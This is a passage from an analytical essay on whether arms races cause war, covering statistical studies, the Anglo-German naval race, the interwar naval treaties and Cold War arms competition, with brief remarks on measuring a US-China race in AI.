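Diehl's result is weaker evidence against a link between arms races and war than it first appears. Disputes that followed a race still became wars almost twice as often as other disputes, but there were only 13 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. So few disputes could also hide a large effect. If racing tripled the risk of war, from 12 to 37 per cent, 13 disputes would still produce three wars or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. Sample's study had about three times as many disputes, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as hers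 only about once in 3,000 tries.

Sample's count is the most believable of the three, and it shows that arms races are a poor warning of war. A government that expected war whenever a dispute followed an arms race would have been wrong 39 times out of 53. It would also have missed the 17 wars, out of 31, that began without a race.

### The disputes that never happened

Studies that count disputes leave out any arms race that frightens both sides so much that no dispute breaks out, and coding the data more carefully can't fix this.

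Studies that look only at disputes can make arms races seem more dangerous than they are. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 similar pairs don't. Among the pairs that don't race, 40 get into a dispute and 4 of those disputes become wars. Racing deters most disputes, so only 10 of the racing pairs have one, but these are the most determined enemies and 3 of them go to war. Racing has reduced the number of wars from 4 to 3, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would find that 30 per cent escalated after a race and 10 per cent without one, and might conclude that racing tripled the danger.

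Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that saw each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, the opposite of what deterrence theory would predict.

If both effects are causal, they compound. Suppose a race raises the number of disputes in a decade from two to three, and the chance that each becomes a war from 8 to 26 per cent, as in Sample's count. The chance of at least one war in the decade then rises from 15 to 59 per cent.

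Others think the real danger is arming too little. A commentary in War on the Rocks claims that every war after an arms build-up happened because the attacked party was weak. This is hard to test by looking only at wars, because attackers usually choose targets they expect to beat, so almost any victim looks weak afterwards. A fair test would also count the weak states that nobody attacked. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending improve deterrence only modestly. Their result doesn't support the claim that arms races cause war, but it suggests that a country can't expect to buy much safety by spending more.

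### Cause or companion

Arms races and wars may go together because hostile states are more likely to have both. Suppose there are 100 hostile pairs of states, of which 80 race, and 100 friendly pairs, of which 10 race. Each hostile pair has a 10 per cent chance of war and each friendly pair a 1 per cent chance, whether or not it races. On average, 9 per cent of the racing pairs would fight, compared with 2.6 per cent of the others. Racing has no effect in this example, yet the ratio between the two rates is slightly larger than the one Sample found.

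Gibler and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that hostility causes both arms races and war by studying only rivals and by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war. They still found a link between arms races and war. This supports a causal effect, but these methods can account only for hostility that researchers can measure. A government that privately expects war in three years will start arming now, and researchers may later find evidence of the weapons but not of the expectation.

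Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for research that could show whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be indirect if, for example, a race strengthened hardliners who later refused to compromise, as the political scientist John Vasquez has argued. A government might break an indirect link by continuing to negotiate while it arms, but if the link is spurious, slowing the race would not change the risk of war.

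Charles Glaser's review *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000) explains that an arms race itself adds to the danger of war only when a state arms more than its situation requires, perhaps because its armed forces or arms makers want it to. To show that arms races cause war, a study would have to find such excess arming. When arming is a state's best available reply to a threat, the danger comes from the threat, and holding back would leave the state weaker without making it safer. Glaser has since argued that racing can be the best choice even for a security-seeking state if attackers have the advantage, if the state is declining and faces a rising rival, or if new technology makes the weapons in which it leads obsolete.

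Each of these conditions could make war more likely whether or not the state raced. We would therefore expect arms races and wars to be correlated even if every government had armed sensibly. To show that races cause wars, researchers would have to compare states that faced the same threat but armed differently, but the historical record contains few such pairs.

### After nuclear weapons

Most of the great-power wars in these studies were fought before 1945. Since then, no two great powers armed with nuclear weapons have fought a full-scale war, whether they were racing or not, which leaves researchers very little evidence on whether racing makes war between such powers more likely. An average over two centuries could also mislead if nuclear weapons have weakened the link between races and war, as Fearon's arguments about nuclear deterrence suggest they might have.

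Long races between great powers are scarce as well. Seven of the thirteen races on Huntington's list lasted more than ten years, but one of those was between Argentina and Chile, and only one, between the United States and the Soviet Union, involved nuclear weapons. The absence of war in that case is weak evidence that the danger was low. If the chance of war were 2 per cent each year, two rivals would still have a 45 per cent chance of getting through 40 years in peace. At 5 per cent a year, they would have a 13 per cent chance.

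Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk was high throughout the Cold War and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. They attribute this partly to direct communication between the superpowers and to leaders having hours to decide. If they are right, a new race would need the same protections to repeat the Cold War's good record. They expect AI to shorten the time for decisions.

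### What military budgets miss about software and chips

Researchers in this field have mostly identified arms races by rapid growth in military spending, a measure Crescenzi and Diehl urged them to rely on less. A race to improve the quality of weapons can leave budgets flat, so the dispute studies test only whether surges in spending lead to war. They don't show whether races in quality are safer.

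Military budgets would be an even worse guide to a race in AI. Private companies pay for most of the data centres, so that spending never appears in a defence budget. The price of computing also falls. If it halved every two years, a flat budget would buy 32 times as much computing after ten years, and a researcher looking for growth in spending would see no race. Conversely, if the United States and China both spent more on ships and soldiers' pay, their next dispute might count as following an arms race even if neither had done anything new in AI.

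These studies therefore can't show how likely an AI race is to end in war. A better study would measure advanced chips, computing capacity or AI systems in military use, and check whether one side's increases follow the other's. Even then, it would have only one case, an unfinished race between two nuclear powers.

Some of the older findings are still relevant because the United States and China could fight over something other than AI. In Sample's count, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race ended without war. More than half of the wars began without a race, so an agreement to slow AI development would not remove other causes of war, such as a dispute over Taiwan.

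Huntington's sign that a state is preparing for war may also be useful in AI, where it would be a shift of chips, engineers and factories from developing better systems to producing existing weapons in large numbers. The sign is ambiguous, because militaries also buy in bulk when a technology has matured, but outsiders might see it more easily than progress inside a laboratory.

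## Naval races before 1939

A battleship was hard to hide and took two or three years to build, so naval rivals could see more of each other's plans than rivals in AI can. They also argued about the cost in public and several times discussed slowing down. Britain and Germany failed to reach an agreement before 1914, but Britain, the United States and Japan reached one in 1922.

### The two-power standard

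In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, First Lord of the Admiralty and so the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that the fleet should at least equal those of any two other countries. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he had hoped two years earlier that Britain would never need to start another battleship. Small torpedo boats had slowed the race by making battleships seem a poor investment, and France had almost stopped building them. Within a few years, quick-firing guns and new explosives brought battleships back into favour, and the race resumed.

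The resolution in Hansard's *Naval Defence* authorised £21.5 million for new ships, spread over up to seven years. France and Russia responded by raising their own naval spending, according to EBSCO.

### Dreadnoughts and the scare of 1909

Germany joined the competition with navy laws in 1898 and 1900. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted two big ships for every three British ones. He thought this would be enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Tirpitz also hoped a strong fleet would make Germany an attractive ally. Instead, Britain settled its quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

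In 1906 Britain launched *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that the British and German navies began counting dreadnoughts separately. Germany planned three large ships a year from 1906, and in 1908 it raised this to four a year for the next four years.

The British then overestimated Germany's shipbuilding. As The Spectator (1909) reported, Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Germany had ordered four ships ahead of schedule and might have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 instead of 13. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for one early contract to avoid laying off workers. The British government promised four dreadnoughts at once and four more if necessary, and built all eight.

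Official figures in Hansard (1912) show that Germany completed 14 battleships between the start of 1906 and July 1912, plus three dreadnought cruisers, one of them still on trials. At least five of the battleships were of the older type, so Germany had at most 12 dreadnoughts, including the cruisers. That was fewer than even the lower forecast for April 1912. British officials could count hulls in a shipyard, but McKenna was worried about contracts and gun orders, which were much harder to see.

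The counts below of the two fleets come from Hansard, the naval historian Maurer (2014), The Spectator (1913) and 1914-1918-online, and cover different dates and types of ship.

| Ships counted | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships completed, 1899–1905 | 27 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Battleships and dreadnought cruisers completed, 1906 to July 1912 | 23 | 17 | 1.4 |
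| Battleships and battle cruisers launched, around 1908–12 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Planned for the six years from 1912 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Dreadnoughts built or building at the outbreak of war | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

Germany narrowed the gap for a time, but by 1914, after 16 years of heavy spending, it was still well short of two ships for every three British ones.

### Who could pay

Money explains much of this. In 1909 David Lloyd George, the British finance minister, proposed the People's Budget, which raised taxes on the rich to pay for dreadnoughts and welfare. The House of Lords rejected it, the government fought an election over it, and it became law in April 1910. Two years later Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, credited the budget with paying for the fleet "without additional taxation or recourse to borrowing" (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*).

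Germany was already paying for the largest army in Europe, and its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. The central government relied mainly on customs duties and taxes on goods, because the individual states guarded their right to tax incomes. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow resigned in 1909 after failing to get new taxes through the Reichstag, the German parliament. In 1912 the treasury secretary, Adolf Wermuth, resigned rather than accept another increase in naval spending. Maurer finds that Germany's naval budget almost doubled during the main years of the race, while Britain's rose by a little over 40 per cent from a larger base.

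Churchill also expected Germany to face growing costs for its crews. A new ship costs most while it is under construction, but its crew needs pay and then pensions for a generation. He told the Commons that Germany had not yet felt the burden of these costs and that they might eventually slow its shipbuilding, an effect Richardson called fatigue.

In Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, Churchill explained that Britain's naval budget for 1913–14 was well above that for 1911–12, even though the country was doing less work on battleships. One reason was that the navy was keeping more ships fully manned.

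### Why Haldane came home with nothing

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. The British wanted substantial cuts in German shipbuilding. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war and help in acquiring colonies.

Neither Britain nor Germany needed the deal enough to make the concession it required. Britain was ahead and could afford to stay ahead, and a promise of neutrality could have ended its friendship with France and Russia. Germany saw its fleet as the best means of getting such a promise, so it had no reason to limit the fleet first.

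Germany went ahead with a new navy law. Tirpitz had wanted to build three dreadnoughts a year instead of two from 1912 to 1917, which would have added six ships, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, a popular history. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg and the ambassador in London objected, and the final law added three. Churchill was more worried that the law would enlarge the active fleet from 17 battleships to 25, ready for use all year round, as he explained in Hansard's *Additional Number of Men and Boys*. This made a surprise attack easier even though most of the ships already existed.

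### Churchill's building holiday

In March 1912, Churchill offered to start no large ships in 1913 if Germany also started none. Otherwise, he expected Germany to start three and Britain to start five in response. Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million by accepting. The offer required no treaty or inspectors, because Britain normally waited for Germany to begin its ships before starting its own.

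Churchill's offer to cancel five British ships if Germany cancelled three was, on paper, a good one for Germany. Earlier in the same speech, he had argued that the numerical difference between two fleets matters in battle, not the ratio. The cancellations would have left the ratio about the same but reduced the difference by two. Britain would also have lost little by waiting, because a battleship started later would have a newer design.

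He repeated the offer twice in 1913. In October he proposed that Britain drop four ships and Germany two. He estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Germany turned him down each time, and Maurer's account of the German side gives several reasons. Kaiser Wilhelm II said that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and he regarded any limit on his fleet as an insult. The German government still wanted a political agreement first. A pause in building might also have put shipyard workers out of work.

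Tirpitz feared that the idea of a naval holiday would be popular. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in January 1912. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that the Reichstag was becoming less hostile to a holiday because defence was costing taxpayers so much. Churchill's public offers therefore threatened him at home, as private offers would not have, and this gave him more reason to stop them.

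German officials also suspected a trick, with some reason. Churchill needed the votes of Liberals who hated naval spending. In May 1914 he privately admitted that he didn't expect an agreement and hoped a German refusal would make his budget easier to defend. By Kydd's reasoning, the offer was therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

Many British officials disliked the idea too. Eyre Crowe at the Foreign Office thought negotiating was dangerous because Germany would not bargain honestly. Other critics said that repeating a rejected offer made Britain look tired of the race. Churchill's last plan was to visit the German naval regatta at Kiel in June 1914 with proposals for smaller battleships, less concentrated fleets and mutual inspection. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey and Prime Minister Asquith stopped him.

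Maurer blames German stubbornness for the failure, while Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Churchill's admission supports Bönker on the prospects of success. But Tirpitz worried about the mood in the Reichstag, which he would hardly have done if the offer had been meaningless. Bethmann Hollweg was not free to accept it, so nobody found out what would have happened if he had been.

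### A slowdown without an agreement

Germany slowed its naval building anyway, because its leaders decided that they needed a bigger army more than a bigger fleet. Russia was rebuilding its forces after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and the Balkan War of 1912 had weakened Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, by strengthening Serbia. The army took most of the new money in 1912 and 1913.

In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept 16 British dreadnoughts for every 10 German ones, according to Mental Floss. Churchill had announced the same ratio a year before, but the two men disagreed about whether to count ships paid for by British colonies and dominions. The Spectator reported Churchill's view that the governments now practically agreed on the size of their fleets by "an independent coincidence of opinion" rather than through a bargain.

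This seems to contradict his statement to Parliament in February 1914 that there had been no reduction in German construction (Hansard, 1914), but both statements can be true. Germany was building everything its law required, and slightly more than it had planned in early 1912. But 14 ships over the six years from 1912 is only 2.3 a year, about 40 per cent below the four a year set by the 1908 law.

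Churchill had also said that Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. In Richardson's terms, a race with such a strong reaction is stable only if Germany adds less than half a ship for each extra British one. Germany was adding almost none by then. Tirpitz himself had concluded by the spring of 1914 that more German ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead, though the Kaiser still wanted them.

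### Did the naval race help to cause the war?

Some historians treat the race as a cause of the war, and others point out that it had eased by the time war came. A second article in 1914-1918-online describes it as lasting until the war began. Bönker thinks that Britain had won it almost as soon as it started and that it did not cause the decision for war in 1914. But he argues that it left Britain and Germany hostile and distrustful, and that losing it made Germany's leaders more afraid of losing their place as a world power. He thinks they would not have taken the risks they did in July 1914 without this fear.

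The timing of the First World War suggests that the naval race did not directly cause it. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, over Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia, and army timetables hurried governments along. German generals feared Russia's growing army, not Britain's lead in battleships. The naval race probably had more effect on who fought. It had turned even Liberals who disliked military spending against Germany, which made it easier for Britain to join France and Russia. Britain might have done so anyway after Germany invaded Belgium.

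The slowdown at sea also did little for peace because Germany spent the money on its army instead. It had eased its naval race with Britain to compete harder with France and Russia on land, where there was no crisis stability.

### The Washington Treaty

After the First World War, the leading naval powers were Britain, the United States and Japan. The Americans and Japanese were each building large new fleets, and the British were preparing to respond. None of the three governments was confident that it could keep paying. Britain was deep in debt, the US Congress was reluctant to fund the ships it had approved in 1916, and Japan spent nearly a third of its government budget on the navy in 1921.

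In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each country should scrap, including many that the United States was still building. In February 1922 the powers signed a treaty that stopped battleship construction for ten years, with a few exceptions such as two new British ships. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy were allowed 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

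Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Its naval planners believed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent larger than Japan's, but at 60 per cent it would be 67 per cent larger, which was enough to attack by the planners' standard.

Hughes knew that Japan would give way. The Black Chamber, a small American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. In late November Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65 per cent and to accept 60 if they had to, so Hughes held out for 60. The difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The code-breaking improved the terms for the United States, but it doesn't explain why all three governments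 wanted a treaty.

Japan accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the American-ruled Philippines. Without strong bases there, an American fleet fighting near Japan would have been thousands of miles from its main repair yards. In Jervis's terms, the ban gave defence the advantage, so Japan could feel reasonably safe with a smaller fleet.

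### Cruisers and the London Treaty

The Washington Treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. It did not limit how many a country could build. The main navies were soon building cruisers up to the permitted size, and the competition moved from battleships to cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer large ones.

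In the London Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

| Type of ship | Japan's allowance compared with that of the United States |
|---|---|
| Cruisers with 8-inch guns | 60 per cent |
| Smaller cruisers and destroyers | About 70 per cent |
| Submarines | Equal |

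The Americans also agreed to delay building some large cruisers, so that in practice Japan would keep about 70 per cent of American strength in that type for most of the treaty's term. France and Italy did not accept these limits.

The compromise split the Japanese navy. Officers of the Treaty Faction thought that Japan would lose an unlimited race against a much richer country, while those of the Fleet Faction, under Admiral Katō Kanji, thought that the ratios left Japan unable to defend itself. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed the treaty through over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year. In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, which worsened Japan's relations with the countries whose restraint it relied on.

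In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. It walked out of new talks in London in January 1936, when the other powers refused to allow it an equal fleet. In 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

### What made restraint possible, and what ended it

The 1922 limits on battleships were easier to enforce because battleships could be counted and took a long time to build. A country that broke the limits could not have finished many before the others noticed and responded. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers did exceed the permitted 10,000 tons, which foreign observers could not detect by counting ships, but this did not greatly change the balance. The treaties collapsed because Japan left openly, not because of hidden cheating, which was the main threat to restraint in the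 repeated games.

These technical conditions were not enough by themselves, since ships were just as easy to count in 1912 and took about as long to build. Finances were different in 1921, when all three main powers were looking for a way to spend less. Before 1914 Germany was under financial strain, but the People's Budget had solved Britain's problem for the time being, so Britain could offer a building holiday without needing one. In 1921 the United States, the country best able to win the race, also offered to scrap ships it was already building, a far larger concession than Churchill's.

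Hughes's demands were also easier to meet, because governments can trade limits on weapons for similar limits more easily than for changes in their alliances. He asked for limits on ships and was willing to include limits on bases, whereas the Germans had asked Haldane for British neutrality in a European war.

Financial strain did not reliably restrain naval building in the long run. In the early 1930s Japan left the gold standard and borrowed to pay for its armed forces. In 1933, with the Depression straining government finances, President Roosevelt put $238 million of public-works money into warships, partly to create jobs. Most of the conditions that had helped limit navies in 1922 were still present when Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Ships were easy to count and slow to build, and the United States could still outbuild Japan. But the officers and politicians who thought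 Japan was safer inside the treaties had lost the argument at home.

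## The Cold War competition

Five years after the naval treaties expired, Japan attacked the United States. The next long race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ran from the late 1940s to 1991 without open war between them, although Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea and millions of people died in wars in which the two powers backed opposite sides. The rivals kept replacing their weapons with better ones for more than forty years, the longest such race on record, until the Soviet Union gave up.

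### What each side paid

American defence spending peaked at about 14 per cent of national output in 1953, during the Korean War. It was around 9 per cent for much of the 1960s and 5 or 6 per cent by 1980, depending on what one counts. It was 6.7 per cent in 1986, after several years of President Reagan's build-up.

The Soviet share is much harder to establish. The government published a defence budget, but from the 1960s it was a small fraction of actual spending. In 1980 the official budget was less than Soviet citizens spent on sugar and sweets in state shops, according to an article from the Hoover Institution. Western governments therefore made their own estimates.

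| Who made the estimate | Period | Soviet defence as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Council | 1953 | About 17 per cent |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), before May 1976 | Early 1970s | Under 8 per cent |
| CIA, after May 1976 | Early 1970s | 11 to 13 per cent |
| CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency | Early 1980s | 15 to 17 per cent |
| Soviet government, published budget | 1980 | 2.8 per cent |
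| Soviet government, Gorbachev's revised figure | 1989 | 8.4 per cent |

The CIA caused an uproar in Washington in 1976 when it raised its estimate of Soviet military spending. Noren explains in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that about 90 per cent of the increase came from new information about Soviet prices and costs, not from the discovery of more weapons. The agency had counted Soviet tanks roughly correctly but had greatly underestimated the labour and steel needed to make each one. The revision therefore suggested that the Soviet Union was under more strain and less efficient than the CIA had thought, but no stronger militarily. But many people in Congress and the Pentagon concluded that the CIA's numbers were unreliable.

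In 1983 the CIA revised its figures again. It had been reporting that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, but now found that growth had slowed and that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. Senior CIA officials and officials in the Pentagon resisted this finding, which came as Reagan's build-up was gathering pace.

There was also a dispute about how to compare the two countries' military spending. The CIA estimated what it would have cost the United States to reproduce the Soviet forces, and by that measure Soviet spending was 50 per cent above American spending in 1976 and about 15 per cent above it in 1983. But this method counted Soviet conscripts, who earned almost nothing, at American soldiers' pay, so a pay rise in the US Army made the Soviet army look more expensive.

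Soviet leaders were not much better informed. The Hoover article reports that only a handful of people knew the true budget, and that some Western observers suspected nobody did. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to publish a credible figure, the party's secretary for the defence industry proposed an artificial one that would make the Soviet burden look "not worse" than those of the advanced capitalist countries. The figure of 77.3 billion roubles that Gorbachev released in May 1989 met that requirement. CIA analysts thought the true figure might be 130 to 160 billion. A study reported in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* had put the burden at 10 to 15 per cent of output. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, found a document from 1982 with figures higher than any earlier estimate, though he could not be certain it was genuine.

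Soviet military spending was most plausibly around 15 per cent of output in the 1980s. In the CIA's final series, which uses 1982 prices throughout, the share fell from 24 per cent in 1951 to 14 per cent in 1959 and then stayed between 14 and 16 per cent until 1990. The apparent rise between the early 1970s and the early 1980s may therefore be partly due to changes in the prices used. To match American spending, the Soviet Union had to spend a larger share of its output because its economy was smaller. If its economy was half the size of the American one, matching American spending of 6 per cent of output would have taken 12 per cent of Soviet output.

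In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) doubted that the Soviet defence budget was simply a response to the American one. He thought its steady growth in the 1960s and 1970s reflected the priorities of the Soviet leadership, and the institutions that served them, more than outside threats.

### Eisenhower and the long haul

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, when the American share was at its peak. The outgoing administration had left him a plan for about $20 billion in additional spending, roughly 5 per cent of a year's national output. His advisers disagreed about whether the country could afford such sums indefinitely. The National Security Council's earlier *Restatement of Basic National Security Policy* had named Soviet power and a serious weakening of the American economy as the two principal threats.

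The argument peaked on 7 October 1953 at a meeting of the National Security Council (1953), the president's main forum for military and foreign policy. One side wanted to meet the costs of security first, while the other saw both Soviet power and damage to the American economy as threats. Eisenhower leaned towards the second view because the contest would be long. Americans would make large sacrifices for two or three years, he said, but "no eloquence would sell this proposition to the American people for the indefinite future". After that, the government would need compulsory controls and would damage the way of life it was defending. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, said one could squeeze the country for five years but not for twenty.

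John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected that nobody had yet worked out what an adequate defence would cost, so a decision to balance the budget would be "reached in the dark". Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, pointed out that American living standards had never been higher and thought it foolish to say that the country could spend no more. Humphrey admitted that neither side had evidence about where the limit on spending lay.

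At the end of the month the National Security Council (1953) adopted a policy, known as the New Look, that relied on the threat of "massive retaliatory damage" while preserving a sound economy. The policy set no date by which the country had to be ready for war. Nuclear weapons were cheaper than soldiers, so the United States cut its army from about 1.5 million men in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, while its nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 weapons to more than 18,000.

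The New Look made the race cheaper but not safer. The same policy paper predicted that once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, threatening general war would do less to prevent small wars. It also warned that Soviet leaders might be tempted to strike first if they believed a surprise attack could destroy the American ability to retaliate. The Kennedy administration later spent more on conventional forces because it wanted options other than surrender and nuclear war.

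Eisenhower's political forecast is hard to test, since no later president asked the country to spend 14 per cent of its output on defence for long. His successors spent heavily for another thirty years, but economic growth made this easier. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year in real terms and defence spending just keeps pace with inflation, defence's share of output halves in about 23 years.

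### Did resistance to taxes help the Americans last?

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) argues that American suspicion of strong government helped the United States sustain its Cold War effort. The book examines how, between 1945 and about 1961, the country raised money and soldiers and directed arms production, research and the industries behind them. In each area, some influential people wanted a larger and more intrusive state than the one that emerged. Congress could block a president who asked for one, opponents could attack any such plan as un-American, and often the president himself didn't want one.

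Friedberg thinks these limits kept the economy dynamic and preserved public support, so the United States could outlast a rival that put few limits on its own state. But he also thinks the consequences could have been catastrophic if the firmest opponents of taxes and government power had won every argument after 1945, because the United States would not have kept up its forces or helped its allies recover.

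This account has two main alternatives. The first is that the United States did build a garrison state, a country organised around preparing for war. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts Friedberg with the historian Michael Hogan, who puts more weight on the damage that Cold War mobilisation did. Friedberg accepts that the federal government grew a great deal, but says it grew much less than the threat might have justified. The second alternative is that nuclear weapons explain the outcome, because they gave even a weak state enormous military force. Friedberg replies that the weapons didn't determine the policy, since there were serious proposals to respond to them with far greater mobilisation, and the Soviet Union, which had the same weapons, built a much more intrusive system.

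His account of why Washington rejected those proposals is more convincing than his claim about the outcome of the Cold War, which rests on comparing two countries that differed in almost every way. The Soviet economy had central planning and collective farms as well as heavy military spending, and any of these could have weakened it. The United States also needed its much greater wealth to sustain its own spending.

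The Soviet government did not need to persuade taxpayers to support military spending, and for decades it hid from them how much they paid. According to the Hoover article, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, thought that myths about vast military spending helped to excuse the country's low living standards. That kind of support lasts only as long as people cannot discuss the spending openly, and in the late 1980s Gorbachev let them discuss it.

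### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence had few ways to check. In early 1960 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to fire by mid-1961, and the air force expected more. John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

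By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had lowered the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was lower still. The United States already had several times as many, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Domestic politics also mattered, because he had feared that Congress would insist on even more.

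Correcting the mistake didn't calm the race. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States was far ahead, so Khrushchev knew his bluff had failed. The following year he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. After that failed, the Soviet Union began a real build-up, which the imaginary missile gap had helped to cause, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

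Something similar happened with Soviet defence spending in the late 1970s. The CIA kept predicting rapid growth for several years after weapons purchases had levelled off. During those years the United States decided on its own build-up, but the faulty estimate was at most one reason, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have pushed it that way anyway. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, Robert Gates later suggested, while deputy director of the CIA, that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s might have seen the threat from outside as manageable. If so, the United States missed a pause because it looked at the weapons already in Soviet production and research programmes and assumed that spending would follow.

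### Limits on launchers and on defences

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It limited the United States to 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union to about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors.

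But the agreement didn't limit warheads. The United States had already begun fitting its missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The Soviet Union began to do the same in the mid-1970s. The table gives three of the main types at full deployment.

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
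| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 496 | About 10 | About 5,000 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | Up to 10 | Up to 3,080 |

During the 1970s the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled, while the number of launchers changed much less. The naval powers had made a similar shift from battleships to cruisers, but adding warheads was more dangerous. A missile with ten warheads can destroy several missiles in their silos, and it is a tempting target because one or two enemy warheads could destroy all ten. The cap on launchers therefore made striking first more attractive.

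Washington could have tried harder to limit multiple warheads in the deal, but it was several years ahead in the technology and didn't want to give up its lead. A limit would also have been hard to verify, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of multiple warheads. The two countries did not limit their total number of long-range warheads until the START treaty of 1991, which let inspectors examine the missiles themselves.

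The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, did better, lasting thirty years until the United States withdrew in 2002. It allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one, and admitted this in 1989. The building was so large that American satellites had found it long before it was finished.

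Cost was a major reason for accepting the treaty. Noren cites Pentagon studies from the 1960s, which estimated that for each extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attacking forces, the United States would have to spend $3 to protect 70 per cent of its industry, $2 to protect 60 per cent, or $1 to protect 40 per cent. By Jervis's test, a race between defences and missiles would have grown with every round if the United States had tried to protect most of its industry. The treaty limited defences that neither side could afford to build well. The United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it, while the Soviet Union kept and modernised its own around Moscow.

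### Four attempts to stop first

Sometimes one side stopped without waiting for a treaty. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had already planned, and Soviet tests resumed in the autumn. By early November all three had stopped. This moratorium had no treaty, inspectors or end date, and held for almost three years. France, which had made no such promise, began testing in 1960.

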